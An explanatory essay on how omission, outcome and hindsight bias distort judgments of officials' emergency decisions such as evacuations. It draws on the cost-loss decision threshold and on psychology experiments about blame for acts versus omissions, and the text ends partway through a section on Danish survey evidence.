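# Omission bias, outcome bias and hindsight bias in judging officials' emergency decisions

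## How an emergency decision can be right and still turn out badly

Officials who receive a warning of a flood, an eruption or an industrial accident usually have to decide what to do before anyone can tell whether the danger is real. They can wait, or they can escalate by taking a costly protective step such as ordering an evacuation, declaring an emergency or halting an activity. Voters, journalists, inquiries and courts later judge the decision knowing what happened, which the officials could not know when they made it.

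Psychologists have described three biases that distort how people judge officials' emergency decisions. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm that results from not acting. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result, even when the rater knows everything the decision-maker knew. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how probable or foreseeable it was.

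Calling outcome bias and hindsight bias "biases" assumes a standard for good decisions that does not depend on the result. Meteorologists have such a standard, the cost-loss model, whose literature dates back to at least 1922. Volcanologists have more recently applied it to evacuations.

### Four cases and a threshold

Two choices and two possible outcomes make four cases. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) assigns a cost to each case, where C is the cost of the protective step and L is the loss if the event strikes unprotected people.

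| | The event comes | The event does not come |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials escalate** | Hit: cost C | False alarm: cost C |
| **Officials wait** | Missed warning: loss L | Correct wait: no cost |

The model assumes that protection works completely, so C appears in both cells of the top row. If an evacuation would save only part of what is at risk, L counts only that part. The two unwelcome cases, the false alarm and the missed warning, sound like mistakes, but either can result from a sensible decision.

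Let p be the probability of the event. Officials who escalate lose C whether or not it happens, while officials who wait lose L only if it happens, so waiting loses them p × L on average. Escalating is therefore the better choice when p × L is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L, the decision threshold. Roulston and Smith (2004) calculate this threshold for Aesop's shepherd boy in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, so C is $60, and three sheep worth $200 each make L $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely.

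If evacuating a town below a river costs 10 units and would avert a loss of 200 in a flood, the threshold for evacuating is a flood probability of 10/200, or 5%.

Suppose the forecasters put the chance of a flood at 8%. Waiting has an expected loss of 16 units and evacuating has a loss of 10, so evacuating is right. Yet there is a 92% chance that the river won't flood and the evacuation will be a false alarm. Over a hundred such warnings, a town that always evacuates loses 1,000 units and has to explain about 92 unnecessary evacuations, while a town that never evacuates suffers about eight floods and loses about 1,600 units.

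If the chance of disaster is 3%, waiting becomes the right decision because its expected loss is 6 units, compared with 10 for evacuating. Disaster still follows in 3 of every 100 such cases. Afterwards, anyone can see that the loss was twenty times what evacuating would have caused.

A sound decision can turn out badly even when the forecast is good. Roulston and Smith point out that even perfect probability forecasts would still produce "false" alarms. If forecasters correctly put the chance of a flood at 8%, no flood will follow about 92% of those warnings. The overall share of false alarms depends on how high the forecast probabilities usually are. If forecasts were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a town that evacuated whenever the chance of a flood reached 5% would have false alarms in a little under half its evacuations. For rare disasters, most forecasts are near the low end of the range,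 and the share rises towards 95%.

### Thresholds for real evacuations

Published figures for volcanoes fall on both sides of a 5% threshold. In *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, Marzocchi and Woo (2009) estimated that three months away from home costs about 8,000 euros for each resident near Vesuvius. They set the minimum value of a life saved at 800,000 euros, based on what the authorities were offering families to leave the danger zone for good. The ratio of the two is 1%. But most evacuees would have survived an eruption anyway. If the evacuation would save the lives of only one in ten, each life saved costs ten times as much and the threshold rises to 10%. Marzocchi and Woo offer these figures as an illustration and expect the civil protection authorities to revise the inputs.

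For Auckland, Wild et al. (2023), in *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, calculated evacuation thresholds of about 0.3% to 2% for the probability that volcanic hazards reach a given place. This sevenfold spread comes entirely from whether the evacuation is assumed to last one month or three and whether a life is valued at NZ$4.46 million or NZ$1.8 million, not from any difference in the volcano. Wild et al. add that the formula has no term for the stress of an evacuation, and that the usual estimates omit wider economic damage. Including these would raise the cost of evacuating, C, and therefore the threshold.

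Low thresholds for action fit poorly with scientific habit. Marzocchi and Woo observe that a 5% chance of a pyroclastic flow (a fast avalanche of hot gas and rock) seems to a volcanologist like weak grounds for evacuating a town, while a resident may well find the risk intolerable. When a precaution causes little loss, it can be worth taking even if most alarms are false. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, ran a forecasting model over past seismic records from Ontake, the Japanese volcano whose 2014 eruption killed 63 people. Authorities acting on the model would have responded to 40 false alarms and one real eruption and, by the study's estimate, cut losses by about 90%. That estimate rests on a single eruption and assumes that people would have acted on the alerts, but the reasoning is the same as for the town, because closing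 a summit trail causes very little loss compared with dozens of deaths.

The threshold depends on the quality of its inputs, and it can reasonably be raised or lowered. One reason to lower it is to avoid very large losses. Minimising the average loss treats one loss of 200 as no worse than twenty losses of 10, and a government may reasonably disagree. In Stephenson's worked example, with a cost-loss ratio of 1/10, average loss is lowest when false alarms occur on 8% of the occasions when no event follows. Keeping the worst losses down requires a false alarm rate of 23%, so a cautious government should accept more false alarms.

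Public trust can be a reason to set the warning threshold higher. If people stop obeying after repeated false alarms, a warning at 8% may protect hardly anyone. Roulston and Smith built a simple model in which the share of people who comply equals the warning threshold, and found that for cheap precautions the best threshold rises to about 58%. They chose that relationship for its simplicity and did not measure it. In a fuller version, where high-probability forecasts are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5% of the expected cost. Still, losing trust does harm, and the 10 units in the town's case should be read as including that harm.

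Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, note that the agency issuing a warning and the people receiving it have different stakes. They argue that an agency should put numbers on its losses and let outsiders examine them. An official who fears blame has a personal loss to weigh as well as the public's losses.

### Judging before and after the fact

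Judging a decision ex ante means judging it on what people knew before the outcome, while judging it ex post means judging it after learning the outcome. The town's threshold is an ex ante standard because it depends on p, C and L, and not on what the river later does. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the decision analyst Ward Edwards as saying that a decision "is therefore a bet", good or bad according to the stakes and the odds. They add that an outcome by itself could not have improved the decision unless the decision maker were clairvoyant.

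Outcomes can still be useful evidence, and Baron and Hershey describe two fair ways to use them. First, a judge who does not know what the officials knew can infer something about it from the result. Suppose an inquiry cannot establish whether the officials had a 3% warning or a 30% warning, and thinks the two equally likely. A flood is ten times as probable under the stronger warning, so after a flood the inquiry should put the odds at ten to one that the officials had ignored a 30% risk. Second, a judge can look at many outcomes together. Ten floods in a hundred 3% warnings would be good reason to doubt the 3% figure, although a single flood after such a warning is almost no evidence about the forecasters.

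Both uses apply only when something about the odds is still unknown. If the record shows that the officials had a sound estimate of 3%, the flood provides no further evidence about the quality of their decision.

Good luck can also make a bad decision look right, as when an official waits despite an 8% risk and nobody is hurt. Ardid and colleagues also looked at Ruapehu, a New Zealand volcano with ski fields on its slopes, where two minor eruptions during the years they studied hurt nobody. They attribute this to favourable timing and to how few people were exposed, and warn that risk can build up during a run of quiet years without precautions.

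### The three biases in one town

Omission bias concerns whether officials acted or waited. Suppose officials evacuate a town when the chance of a flood is 8%, and a hospital patient dies on the road. In a neighbouring town, officials wait, and a patient dies in the flood. People show omission bias if they blame the first officials more simply because the death came from something those officials did. They can show this bias even if they judge the odds of a flood correctly.

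Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision differently depending on its result. Suppose two towns are each warned of a 3% chance of flooding, both decide to wait, and the river floods only one of them. A rater who knows and accepts the 3% figure but still gives the flooded town's officials a lower rating is marking them down for bad luck.

Hindsight bias distorts the rater's estimate of the odds. Without the written figure, a rater who knows about the flood might say it must have seemed 20% likely beforehand. Against a threshold of 5%, waiting at 20% would have been a grave mistake, so the rater condemns the officials by applying a sound rule to the wrong number. After a false alarm, the error can go the other way. The rater recalls an 8% warning as 2%, and the evacuation looks like panic.

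Baron and Hershey distinguish two ways that knowing an outcome can affect how people judge a decision. Hindsight bias changes how probable people think the outcome was, which in turn affects their rating of the decision. Outcome bias affects the rating directly, so it can occur even when the probability is fixed. Outside the laboratory, both biases can operate at once, and the judgment may then be further off than either alone would make it.

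### How experiments tell them apart

Experimenters isolate omission bias by describing two cases with the same harm, knowledge and intention, and changing only whether the person acted or held back. For outcome bias, they state the odds and change only the result. For hindsight bias, they leave out the odds, tell only some participants the result, and compare the two groups' estimates of how likely it was.

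These comparisons come in two designs. In a within-subjects design, each participant judges several versions of a case and can compare them. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one version, and the researchers compare groups. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, which was within-subjects, 20 students rated matched medical decisions, some of which ended well and some badly. This design makes small effects easier to tell from random noise, because each person's ratings are compared with their own other ratings. But it also tends to shrink the effects, and many of the students said they had remembered an earlier answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* with a between-subjects design and 692 participants. That design is closer to the public's position after an emergency, because the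 public sees only one outcome.

Researchers report the size of such differences as an effect size, usually written d or g. It is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary (g also corrects for small samples). By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists a 2021 experiment on hindsight bias with 608 participants and an average d of 0.40. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means that about 66% of the higher group score above the lower group's average.

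The labels "small" and "medium" do not show how much an effect matters to the person being judged. If estimates of the flood risk had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a d of 0.40, which is between small and medium, would be a shift of four points. That shift would raise a 3% warning to 7%, and officials who rightly waited would appear to have ignored a risk above the threshold.

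## Omission bias: why harm done by acting draws more blame

Research on omission bias began with vaccines. A parent deciding whether to vaccinate a child is in a similar position to an official who has received a warning, because both taking the protective step and going without it may do harm. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990) asked people to make such decisions about an imaginary child. In one experiment, a flu epidemic threatened to kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. Participants gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

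Any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000 makes the child safer, yet the highest rate most participants would accept was well below 9. Baron and Ritov (1994) report in *Reference points and omission bias* that the reluctant participants' limit was about 5 on average, and that some would accept no risk from the vaccine. Someone with a limit of 5 treats one death from the vaccine as about as bad as two from the flu. Suppose officials in the town by the river gave the same double weight to everything an evacuation costs. The cost would rise from 10 units to 20 and the threshold from 5% to 10%, so they would not evacuate on an 8% warning, even though they should.

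Ritov and Baron also told some participants that the vaccine was deadly only to a "risk group" of children. This made people more reluctant to vaccinate, although the overall risk was the same and no test could show whether their child belonged to the group. Telling participants about a risk group for deaths from the flu made no difference. Reluctance fell sharply when participants learned that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway.

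Baron and Ritov (1994) offer one possible explanation for this pattern. People compare outcomes with what would happen if they did nothing, so deaths from the vaccine look like losses and prevented flu deaths look like gains, and people generally give losses more weight. If the same children would die either way, there are no losses or gains to weigh. But this doesn't explain why some people refused to accept any risk, unless they gave no weight to the lives the vaccine would save.

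### The tennis player and the salad dressing

*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) asked people to judge somebody else, whereas the vaccine studies asked them what they would do themselves. In the paper's best-known story, a club player called John has reached a tournament final against the champion Ivan Lendl. John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing, and Ivan eats it and gets a stomach ache. In another, Ivan orders the dressing himself, and John says nothing, though he could have warned him. John knows and wants the same things in both endings, and Ivan ends up just as ill.

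Of 57 students, 37 (65%) rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated an omission as worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident wants to protect the guilty driver and either lies to the police or keeps quiet. Here, 39 students (68%) judged silence less harshly than lying. Among students who saw a difference, the average gap was 28 points on a 100-point scale, though a few gave ratings only one point apart. When asked to imagine themselves on a jury in the tennis case, 34 students wanted John to pay more if he had recommended the dressing.

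The students gave considered answers, since the researchers paid them by the hour, showed them the endings side by side and asked for written reasons. About a third of the students drew no distinction between the endings, often because John's intention was the same in each.

Another experiment came closer to an official's position. The 48 participants imagined a patient with an infection that carried a 20% chance of permanent brain damage. A procedure would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage. Participants rated treating and doing nothing from the points of view of a physician, a patient, and a public health official deciding for many patients. They then rated both options again with the two risks swapped.

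Averaged over both versions, participants rated doing nothing 16 points higher than treating, on a scale from −100 to 100. The gap was 23 points in the official's role, 11 in the physician's and 14 in the patient's, but the differences between roles could be due to chance. Most participants still preferred the safer option. When that was treatment, the average ratings in the official's role were 46 for treating and −38 for doing nothing. Participants preferred the more dangerous option in 13% of comparisons when it meant doing nothing, and in 2% when it meant treating. One participant who preferred doing nothing when it was riskier explained that with treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

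### How well the finding holds up

Spranca and colleagues let participants compare John's speech with his silence. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) tested whether the asymmetry depends on that comparison by repeating the tennis and witness stories with a between-subjects design in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 313 Americans online. Participants had to answer questions about the story correctly before they could judge it.

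Participants still rated harmful acts as more immoral than harmful omissions, with a d of 0.45 for the tennis story and 0.47 for the witness story. Responsibility, which the researchers measured by how much compensation the victim should get, differed by a d of 0.53 and 0.40, respectively. Everyone read the tennis story first, so the witness story could not have influenced its results.

In a classic comparison, two investors lose the same amount, one by switching shares and the other by staying put, and people expect the one who switched to feel more regret. Jamison and colleagues expected the same pattern, but their participants thought that John and the witness would regret an omission slightly more than an act (d of about 0.2 to 0.3). Perhaps participants imagined a schemer who wished he had done more to win. Jamison and colleagues also suggest that people don't attribute remorse to someone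 they have already condemned. Participants blamed most the people they thought regretted least, so a belief that people who act regret it more can't explain the extra blame for acts in these stories.

Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles. The average effect was g = 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77, which ranges from less than a small effect to nearly a large one. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for people's own decisions. Some tests showed signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, and others did not, but the effect remained after most corrections.

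The direction of that average is more certain than its size. *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, Yeung, Yay and Feldman's poster on a preliminary version of the analysis, reported g = 0.80. It also attributed 94% of the variation between results to real differences between studies and the rest to chance. Some situations produce a strong asymmetry and others produce little or none, so an average of 0.45 is a poor guide to any particular situation.

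The way people compare cases may partly explain this bias. In the poster's figures, the effect was larger when the same people judged both acts and omissions, although this difference was significant in only one of two statistical models. In Bartels (2008), when people evaluated both options in a dilemma together, the total harm affected their approval, but whether someone did the harm or allowed it did not. They could see how much harm the alternative would have caused, whereas students reading about John compared two ways of causing the same stomach ache, so there was no difference in harm to consider. Seeing both harms doesn't always remove the bias, though, since participants in the brain-damage experiment were shown both risks.

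### The dispute over vaccines

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions*, argued that researchers had shown neither that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate nor that such reluctance would be a bias. They gave 103 students and 192 other adults a choice in which the disease and the vaccine were equally risky. A clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate, although a general preference for inaction should have led most of them to refuse.

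Connolly and Reb blamed the earlier results on how researchers had put the question. Naming the highest death rate one would tolerate is odd and difficult, and a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating is easier to interpret. Jamison and colleagues recount that critics have also pointed out that some people reject on principle any option that might kill a child, which is weak evidence of how they treat acts and omissions in general. In Connolly and Reb's data, the regret people expected to feel if things went badly predicted their intentions. It led some to vaccinate and others to refuse, and few of them mentioned action or inaction when explaining their choice.

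In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov (2004) collected new data with methods meant to answer the criticisms, and again found the bias. They also found a preference for whatever is normal, but it was too small to explain the result. They conceded that people differ a great deal and that some are biased towards action instead. In their view, omission bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority has it.

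Some evidence also comes from real decisions. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), Asch, Baron and colleagues mailed a survey to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had run articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Baron and Ritov (1994) report that mothers who showed the bias were more resistant to the vaccine. But the magazine's readers were not typical parents, and people who already distrust a vaccine may answer hypothetical questions about vaccines accordingly.

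Connolly and Reb make the stronger case that most people do not simply prefer inaction, but their data are much less relevant to blame. Harmful acts still draw more blame than harmful omissions in the tennis and witness stories, which involve no vaccine and no tolerable death rate. The evidence about blame matters more for officials whom others will judge, and Yeung and colleagues also found a stronger effect for blame than for preferences.

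### Why acts draw more blame

Of 26 students who showed omission bias in the tennis story and gave clear answers about causes, 22 said that John did more to cause the stomach ache in the endings where he spoke, and that this justified their ratings. Of 15 who showed no bias, 10 saw no causal difference between the endings.

Spranca and colleagues then used stories that varied one feature at a time to find out what people meant by this. In one, a soldier avoids a difficult mission by blocking a radio message. Of the 27 participants, 14 thought his conduct less bad when the message would have failed to arrive even if he had not been there. In other stories, 12 participants judged an act more harshly when it involved physical movement, and 9 were more lenient when the harm also had another cause.

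Floods and eruptions have these features. If officials wait and a patient drowns, the river is an obvious cause, and the flood would have happened without the officials. If a patient dies during an evacuation, the officials ordered the journey. Spranca and colleagues argue that this is the wrong way to think about causes when judging a decision, and that a decision should be judged by whether a different choice would have led to a different result. By that test, the two sets of officials are in the same position, since each could have saved a patient by deciding differently.

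Baron and Ritov (2004) attribute omission bias largely to the difference between direct and indirect causation, and much less to the difference between acting and not acting. A vaccine can directly kill the child who receives it, whereas an evacuation order works through drivers, nurses and residents, so any deaths it causes are less direct. If they are right, people may judge such an order less harshly than the vaccine experiments suggest.

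Acts may also draw more blame because they look more deliberate. In the replication by Jamison and colleagues, participants saw more intent in acts than in omissions, with effect sizes (d) of 0.28 in the tennis story and 0.58 in the other. Intent can't be the whole explanation, though. Spranca and colleagues ran a version of the tennis story in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Of 36 participants, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same whether or not he got to speak, but 10 of those 33 still judged him worse for speaking. That is a smaller share than the 65% in the original, but the new version also differed in other ways, including leaving out the outcome.

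A story about a runaway train gives another reason to doubt that people blame harmful acts more merely because acts seem more intentional. A mechanic can switch the train between two tracks, one with three men at the bottom and the other with two. If that explanation were right, people should blame him more for switching the train towards three men than for letting it roll towards them, and also credit him more for switching it towards two. Of 32 participants, 21 ranked switching the train towards three men below letting it roll towards three, and nobody ranked them the other way round. But switching it towards two men earned no matching credit, as 10 participants ranked this above letting it roll towards two and 9 ranked it below. This pattern suggests that an official who acts might get extra blame for a bad result without getting extra praise for a good one.

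The psychologist Peter DeScioli and colleagues have put forward a related idea, that omissions leave less proof of what someone intended. An experiment in DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban's *The omission strategy* (2011) can be read as an example. One player could take either 10 or 90 cents of another player's dollar, or let a 15-second timer run out. If the timer ran out, the taker got 85 cents and the other player got nothing, so both ended up with less than if the taker had chosen 90 cents. A third player could then fine the taker up to 30 cents. The average fine was 21 cents for taking 90 cents and 14 cents for letting the timer run out.

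In a follow-up, takers could reach the 85-cent outcome only by choosing it, and the average fine for it rose to 30 cents. The money was the same, but a click is clearer evidence of intent than an expired timer, which might mean that the taker was slow or distracted. The result fits the causal account equally well, since a click is also an act. When Spranca and colleagues varied whether bystanders could see someone take money that wasn't theirs, it made a moral difference to only 4 of 27 participants. Readers of the tennis story also know exactly what John is thinking, so lack of proof could explain their leniency only as a habit carried over from ordinary life, where people can't know each other's thoughts.

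Takers seemed to understand this advantage. The share who let the timer run out rose from 28% to 51% when a third player could fine them, and from 21% to 49% in a second experiment that added an even split. DeScioli and colleagues conclude that people choose omissions strategically to avoid punishment, and that "bias" is the wrong word for this. The players who lost money were less lenient, judging the expired timer about as wrong as deliberate taking. If this carries over to emergencies, flood victims may be less forgiving than onlookers of officials who waited.

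The remaining explanation is that societies have more rules against doing harm than rules requiring people to prevent it. Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, tested this in games for real money, with 580 participants across four experiments. One player could gain 40 units by pressing a red button, which cost a victim 120. Others could pay 40 to undo the loss by pressing a green button. If nobody did, a bystander could propose fines, and the victim accepted or rejected them. Fining cost the two of them one unit for every three they took away.

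In a version with one taker and two people who failed to help, bystanders proposed fining only the taker in 15% of cases, only the non-helpers in 5%, both in 35% and nobody in 45%. The figures were almost the same with two takers and one non-helper. When there were equal numbers of takers and non-helpers, the average proposed punishment was about 4.2 units for takers and 1.2 for non-helpers.

Handfield and colleagues had suspected that people punish acts more than omissions because doing so takes less effort. If one person drops litter on a beach and dozens walk past it, fining the litterer is much less work than fining everyone who walked past. Participants were slightly more lenient toward whichever side had two culprits, but this effect was about half as large as the gap between acts and omissions. This leniency would do little to protect officials in any case, because usually only a few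 people have the power to order an evacuation.

In the main study, 51% of participants thought it fairer to punish the taking than the failure to help, 30% thought the two equally fair, and 19% favoured punishing the failure to help. The researchers estimated that people with the most lopsided views spent 2.6 units more on punishing an act than an omission, while people with even-handed views spent 0.6 more. Participants answered the fairness question after the game, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. Judgments about causes did not predict punishment, but with only 23 groups the study could easily have missed a link. The game also isn't a pure test of acts against omissions, because takers started the harm, while non-helpers failed to repair what somebody else had done.

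"Norm" can also mean what people usually do. *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020) uses this sense to connect several findings about action and inaction. People react more strongly to a bad result that follows unusual behaviour, because they can easily imagine the usual behaviour instead. When doing nothing is normal, they therefore react more strongly to a bad result that follows action. The review describes an experiment in which an earlier loss had made action the expected response, and the usual pattern of greater regret over action than inaction weakened and even reversed.

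The causal and norm accounts therefore lead to different predictions about officials. If people blame acts more because acts look more like causes, officials who evacuate a town should be blamed more than those who wait, even after a clear warning. If people blame departures from what they expect, a warning may make waiting the unexpected choice and shift more of the blame to it. Studies of how people judge ordinary people support both accounts to some degree, but no experiment described here tests the two against each other in judgments of officials.

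### Doing harm and allowing it

Whether the asymmetry is an error depends on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it when the cases are otherwise alike. Such cases usually differ in other ways. As Spranca and colleagues acknowledge, people who fail to prevent harm often don't know about it, and people who cause harm are more likely to have meant it.

Many philosophers think that causing harm deserves more blame than failing to prevent it. In an example from Philippa Foot, a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning may leave one other person to die elsewhere, but may not run over someone trapped on the road. The person on the road has a right not to be killed, which seems stronger than anyone's claim to be rescued. Another argument is that a rule against harming others leaves people free to live their own lives, while a rule that held them responsible for every harm they could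 have prevented would take up nearly all their time and money.

Spranca and colleagues also give arguments against a moral distinction between acts and omissions. They draw on the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who argued that attempts to define the distinction rely on morally trivial differences. John has only a few ways of getting Ivan to eat the dressing, whereas almost anything he does at dinner counts as not warning him, and it is hard to see why the number of ways should matter. Spranca and colleagues add that examples supporting the distinction often involve other considerations. Refusing to shoot one prisoner to stop a dictator from shooting ten may be right because giving in would invite more such demands. They also suspect that philosophers' intuitions are subject to the same bias as everyone else's. This suspicion is a weaker argument than it seems, because the view that only consequences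 count must also rest on intuitions.

The case for distinguishing harm done by acting from harm allowed by not acting is weaker for someone who chooses on behalf of the public. The argument from freedom mostly does not apply to officials deciding on an evacuation, because they are not giving up their private lives to help strangers. Deciding is their job, and they have public money and legal powers to do it. They also have a weak defense in saying that the flood would have come without them, because their office exists to respond to such emergencies.

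The argument from rights still holds in part. Before a flood, nobody knows exactly who would die on the road and who in the water. If evacuating makes every resident safer, even a person who dies on the way had good reason to want the order given. In the vaccine experiment, one child likewise faces both risks, so a parent's refusal of the safer option is hard to defend.

Things are different when officials know the harm will fall on someone who would otherwise have been safe. Baron and Ritov's 1994 paper mentions a 1972 debate about seeding hurricanes, which means treating their clouds with chemicals to weaken them. Some people opposed seeding even if it would reduce the total damage, because the altered storm would hurt different people and the decision-makers would be responsible. Moving a frail patient raises a similar problem when the journey is more dangerous than the flood. An evacuation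 order also forces people out of their homes. That harm belongs in C, but including it gives no reason to count deaths on the road double.

The characters in the blame experiments differ greatly from these officials. John wants Ivan to be ill, and the witness wants an innocent driver to take the blame. Both are private people with no particular duty to the person they harm. Officials deciding whether to evacuate a town are normally trying to keep people safe. There are no bad intentions in the brain-damage experiment, but its participants were rating their own options and had nobody else to blame. A duty to protect people may also reduce the leniency that omissions usually receive. Yeung and colleagues found some indication that role responsibility changes the size of the effect. In one model from their preliminary analysis, the asymmetry was stronger when the person had no clear responsibility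 for the victim.

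## Officials with a duty to act: when waiting draws more blame

Unlike John, the tennis player who kept quiet about the salad dressing, doctors have a job that requires them to speak up. Baron (1996), in *Do no harm*, uses them to show how a role can change the way people judge an omission. Patients expect their own doctor to read their blood-test results and tell them about any problem, and they can sue a doctor who fails to. They don't expect this of another doctor who happens to see the results on a table. Baron treats the first doctor's silence as a broken promise, because the doctor accepted the duty by taking on the role.

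Like the patient's own doctor, officials in charge of emergencies have a duty to act, because people expect them to respond to threats. This duty might reduce the extra blame that people attach to harmful acts, or reverse it, so that people blame an official who waits more than one who acts and causes the same harm.

### What a role does to an omission

In *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) ran three experiments that varied how close two people were (friends or strangers, for example) and whether one ranked above the other. Participants rated harmful acts, such as lying, as worse than matching omissions, such as withholding the truth, but the gap was smaller when the role carried more responsibility. In those roles, participants seemed to pay more attention to the outcome and less to rules against particular acts.

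In one of the stories Baron describes, someone selling a car doesn't mention a possible fault. Participants thought this silence was worse when the buyer was a friend than when the buyer was a stranger, but they judged an outright lie almost equally bad in both cases. Friendship therefore narrowed the gap between lying and staying silent by making silence seem worse. If public office works the same way, it increases the blame for waiting without excusing officials who act and do harm.

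People can also blame someone more because of rank alone. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018), in *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility*, told 209 participants about a company that saves money by installing a cheaper spare part, which raises its emissions. A manager and a technician discuss the change, and both say they don't care about the environment. When the manager left the decision to the technician, participants thought the two men had caused the harm about equally, but they blamed the manager more, and no less than when he made the decision himself. In versions where the part reduced emissions, the technician got more of the praise. An official who leaves an evacuation decision to a subordinate may likewise gain little protection from blame, although few officials would say they didn't care about the result, as the manager did.

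In their work on blame for government fiscal crises, Wei, Petrovsky and Ni distinguish causal responsibility, which depends on what someone's actions caused, from functional responsibility, which depends on their obligations. Officials who say that a flood would have happened without them dispute only their causal responsibility.

The two kinds of responsibility can also affect each other. If Bob promises to water a neighbour's plants but forgets, and the plants die, people tend to see his failure as a cause, even though everyone else in the street also failed to water them. A duty may therefore change what people see as a cause, which makes it harder to separate the causal explanation of omission bias from the one based on norms.

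### When doing nothing is the unexpected choice

Norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986, holds that people react more strongly to a bad result when it follows unusual behaviour. This may explain why a duty to act might reverse the usual pattern. Feldman and Albarracín (2016) reason in *Norm theory and the action-effect* that when people expect action, doing nothing should stand out.

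In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) gave Dutch students a story about two football coaches whose teams have both lost 4–0. For the next match, one coach fields three new players and the other changes nothing. Both teams lose again, 3–0. Across three experiments, 69% of the students who read this version thought the coach who changed nothing would feel more regret. The figure was 22% when the story didn't mention an earlier match, and 9% when both teams had won the earlier match.

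In one of these experiments, 75 students also rated how responsible each coach was for the latest defeat, on a scale from 1 to 7. After an earlier loss, the average was 5.2 for the coach who changed nothing and 3.2 for the one who made changes. After an earlier win, the averages were 2.9 and 4.6, respectively. With no earlier match, both were 4.0. The differences in rated responsibility statistically accounted for the effect of the earlier result on regret.

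Another experiment, with 100 students, showed that an earlier loss matters only if the coach can learn something from it. A loss to another amateur team suggests that an amateur team needs to change, but a loss to professionals is weak evidence of that. After a loss to amateurs, 42 of 50 students assigned more responsibility for the next defeat to the coach who changed nothing. After a loss to professionals, 28 of 50 did, close to an even split. Warnings may work the same way. People have reason to expect a response when forecasters with a good record warn of a flood, but much less when an alarm goes off every week.

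Regret is an uncertain guide to blame, however. Feldman and Albarracín recount an example from Kahneman and Miller in which two drivers each pick up a hitch-hiker who robs them. Mr Jones almost never gives lifts, while Mr Smith often does. Of 138 participants, 88% thought Mr Jones would feel more regret, but 77% thought other people would criticise Mr Smith more. Mr Jones had broken his own habit, but people found Mr Smith's habit unwise. Feldman's *What is normal?* distinguishes between "normal" as what a person has done before, what people expect, and what society's norms favour. An agency that has never ordered an evacuation is being consistent when it waits, but it may still be blamed if the public expects it to respond.

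Feldman and Albarracín ran four experiments in which they varied the social norm. In the first two, a pair of stock traders each miss out on $1 million, one by switching investments and the other by keeping them. When their company favoured caution, 88% of participants in the first experiment and 87% in the second thought the trader who switched would feel more regret. When it favoured action, the figures were 56% and 48%.

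A third experiment asked each participant to imagine making one of these choices in an invented society. Where people valued inaction, average regret on a scale from 0 to 6 was 5.46 for switching and 2.30 for staying put. Where people valued action, it was 4.16 for switching and 4.89 for staying put, a difference that could be due to chance. The norm of action removed the extra regret for switching, but it did not clearly make people regret staying put more than switching.

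In the second experiment, 77% of participants said the trader who switched was more responsible for the bad result, and the company's norm did not significantly change their answers. This conflicts with the football results, where an earlier defeat shifted responsibility strongly. This may be because a defeat is evidence to a coach that something is wrong, while traders learn from a company's motto only what their colleagues like. An official who has received a credible warning is more like the coach. But researchers on both sides of the dispute over vaccines also tried changing what seemed normal, and Feldman and Albarracín report that neither side found an effect on omission bias.

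People expect goalkeepers to act even when acting doesn't help. Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007), in *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, analysed 286 penalty kicks and calculated that goalkeepers would do best to stay in the centre of the goal, yet they almost always jump to one side. The proposed explanation is that letting in a goal feels worse after standing still. In the researchers' survey of goalkeepers, 25 considered jumping the norm and 7 did not. Feldman and Albarracín think the data only partly support the explanation. Zeelenberg and colleagues suggest that firefighters who fail to act probably get more blame than those who act ineffectively, but their experiments didn't test this.

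### Judging policymakers

The most direct evidence about public officials comes from Denmark. Olsen (2017), in *Responding to problems*, ran two experiments within a nationally representative survey of 2,007 citizens, about policymakers who could either act on a problem or not. In both experiments, citizens rated action more positively than inaction, whatever the outcome, which is the opposite of omission bias. Olsen connects this with earlier evidence of a "norm of action", an expectation that public bodies will do something when performance is poor.

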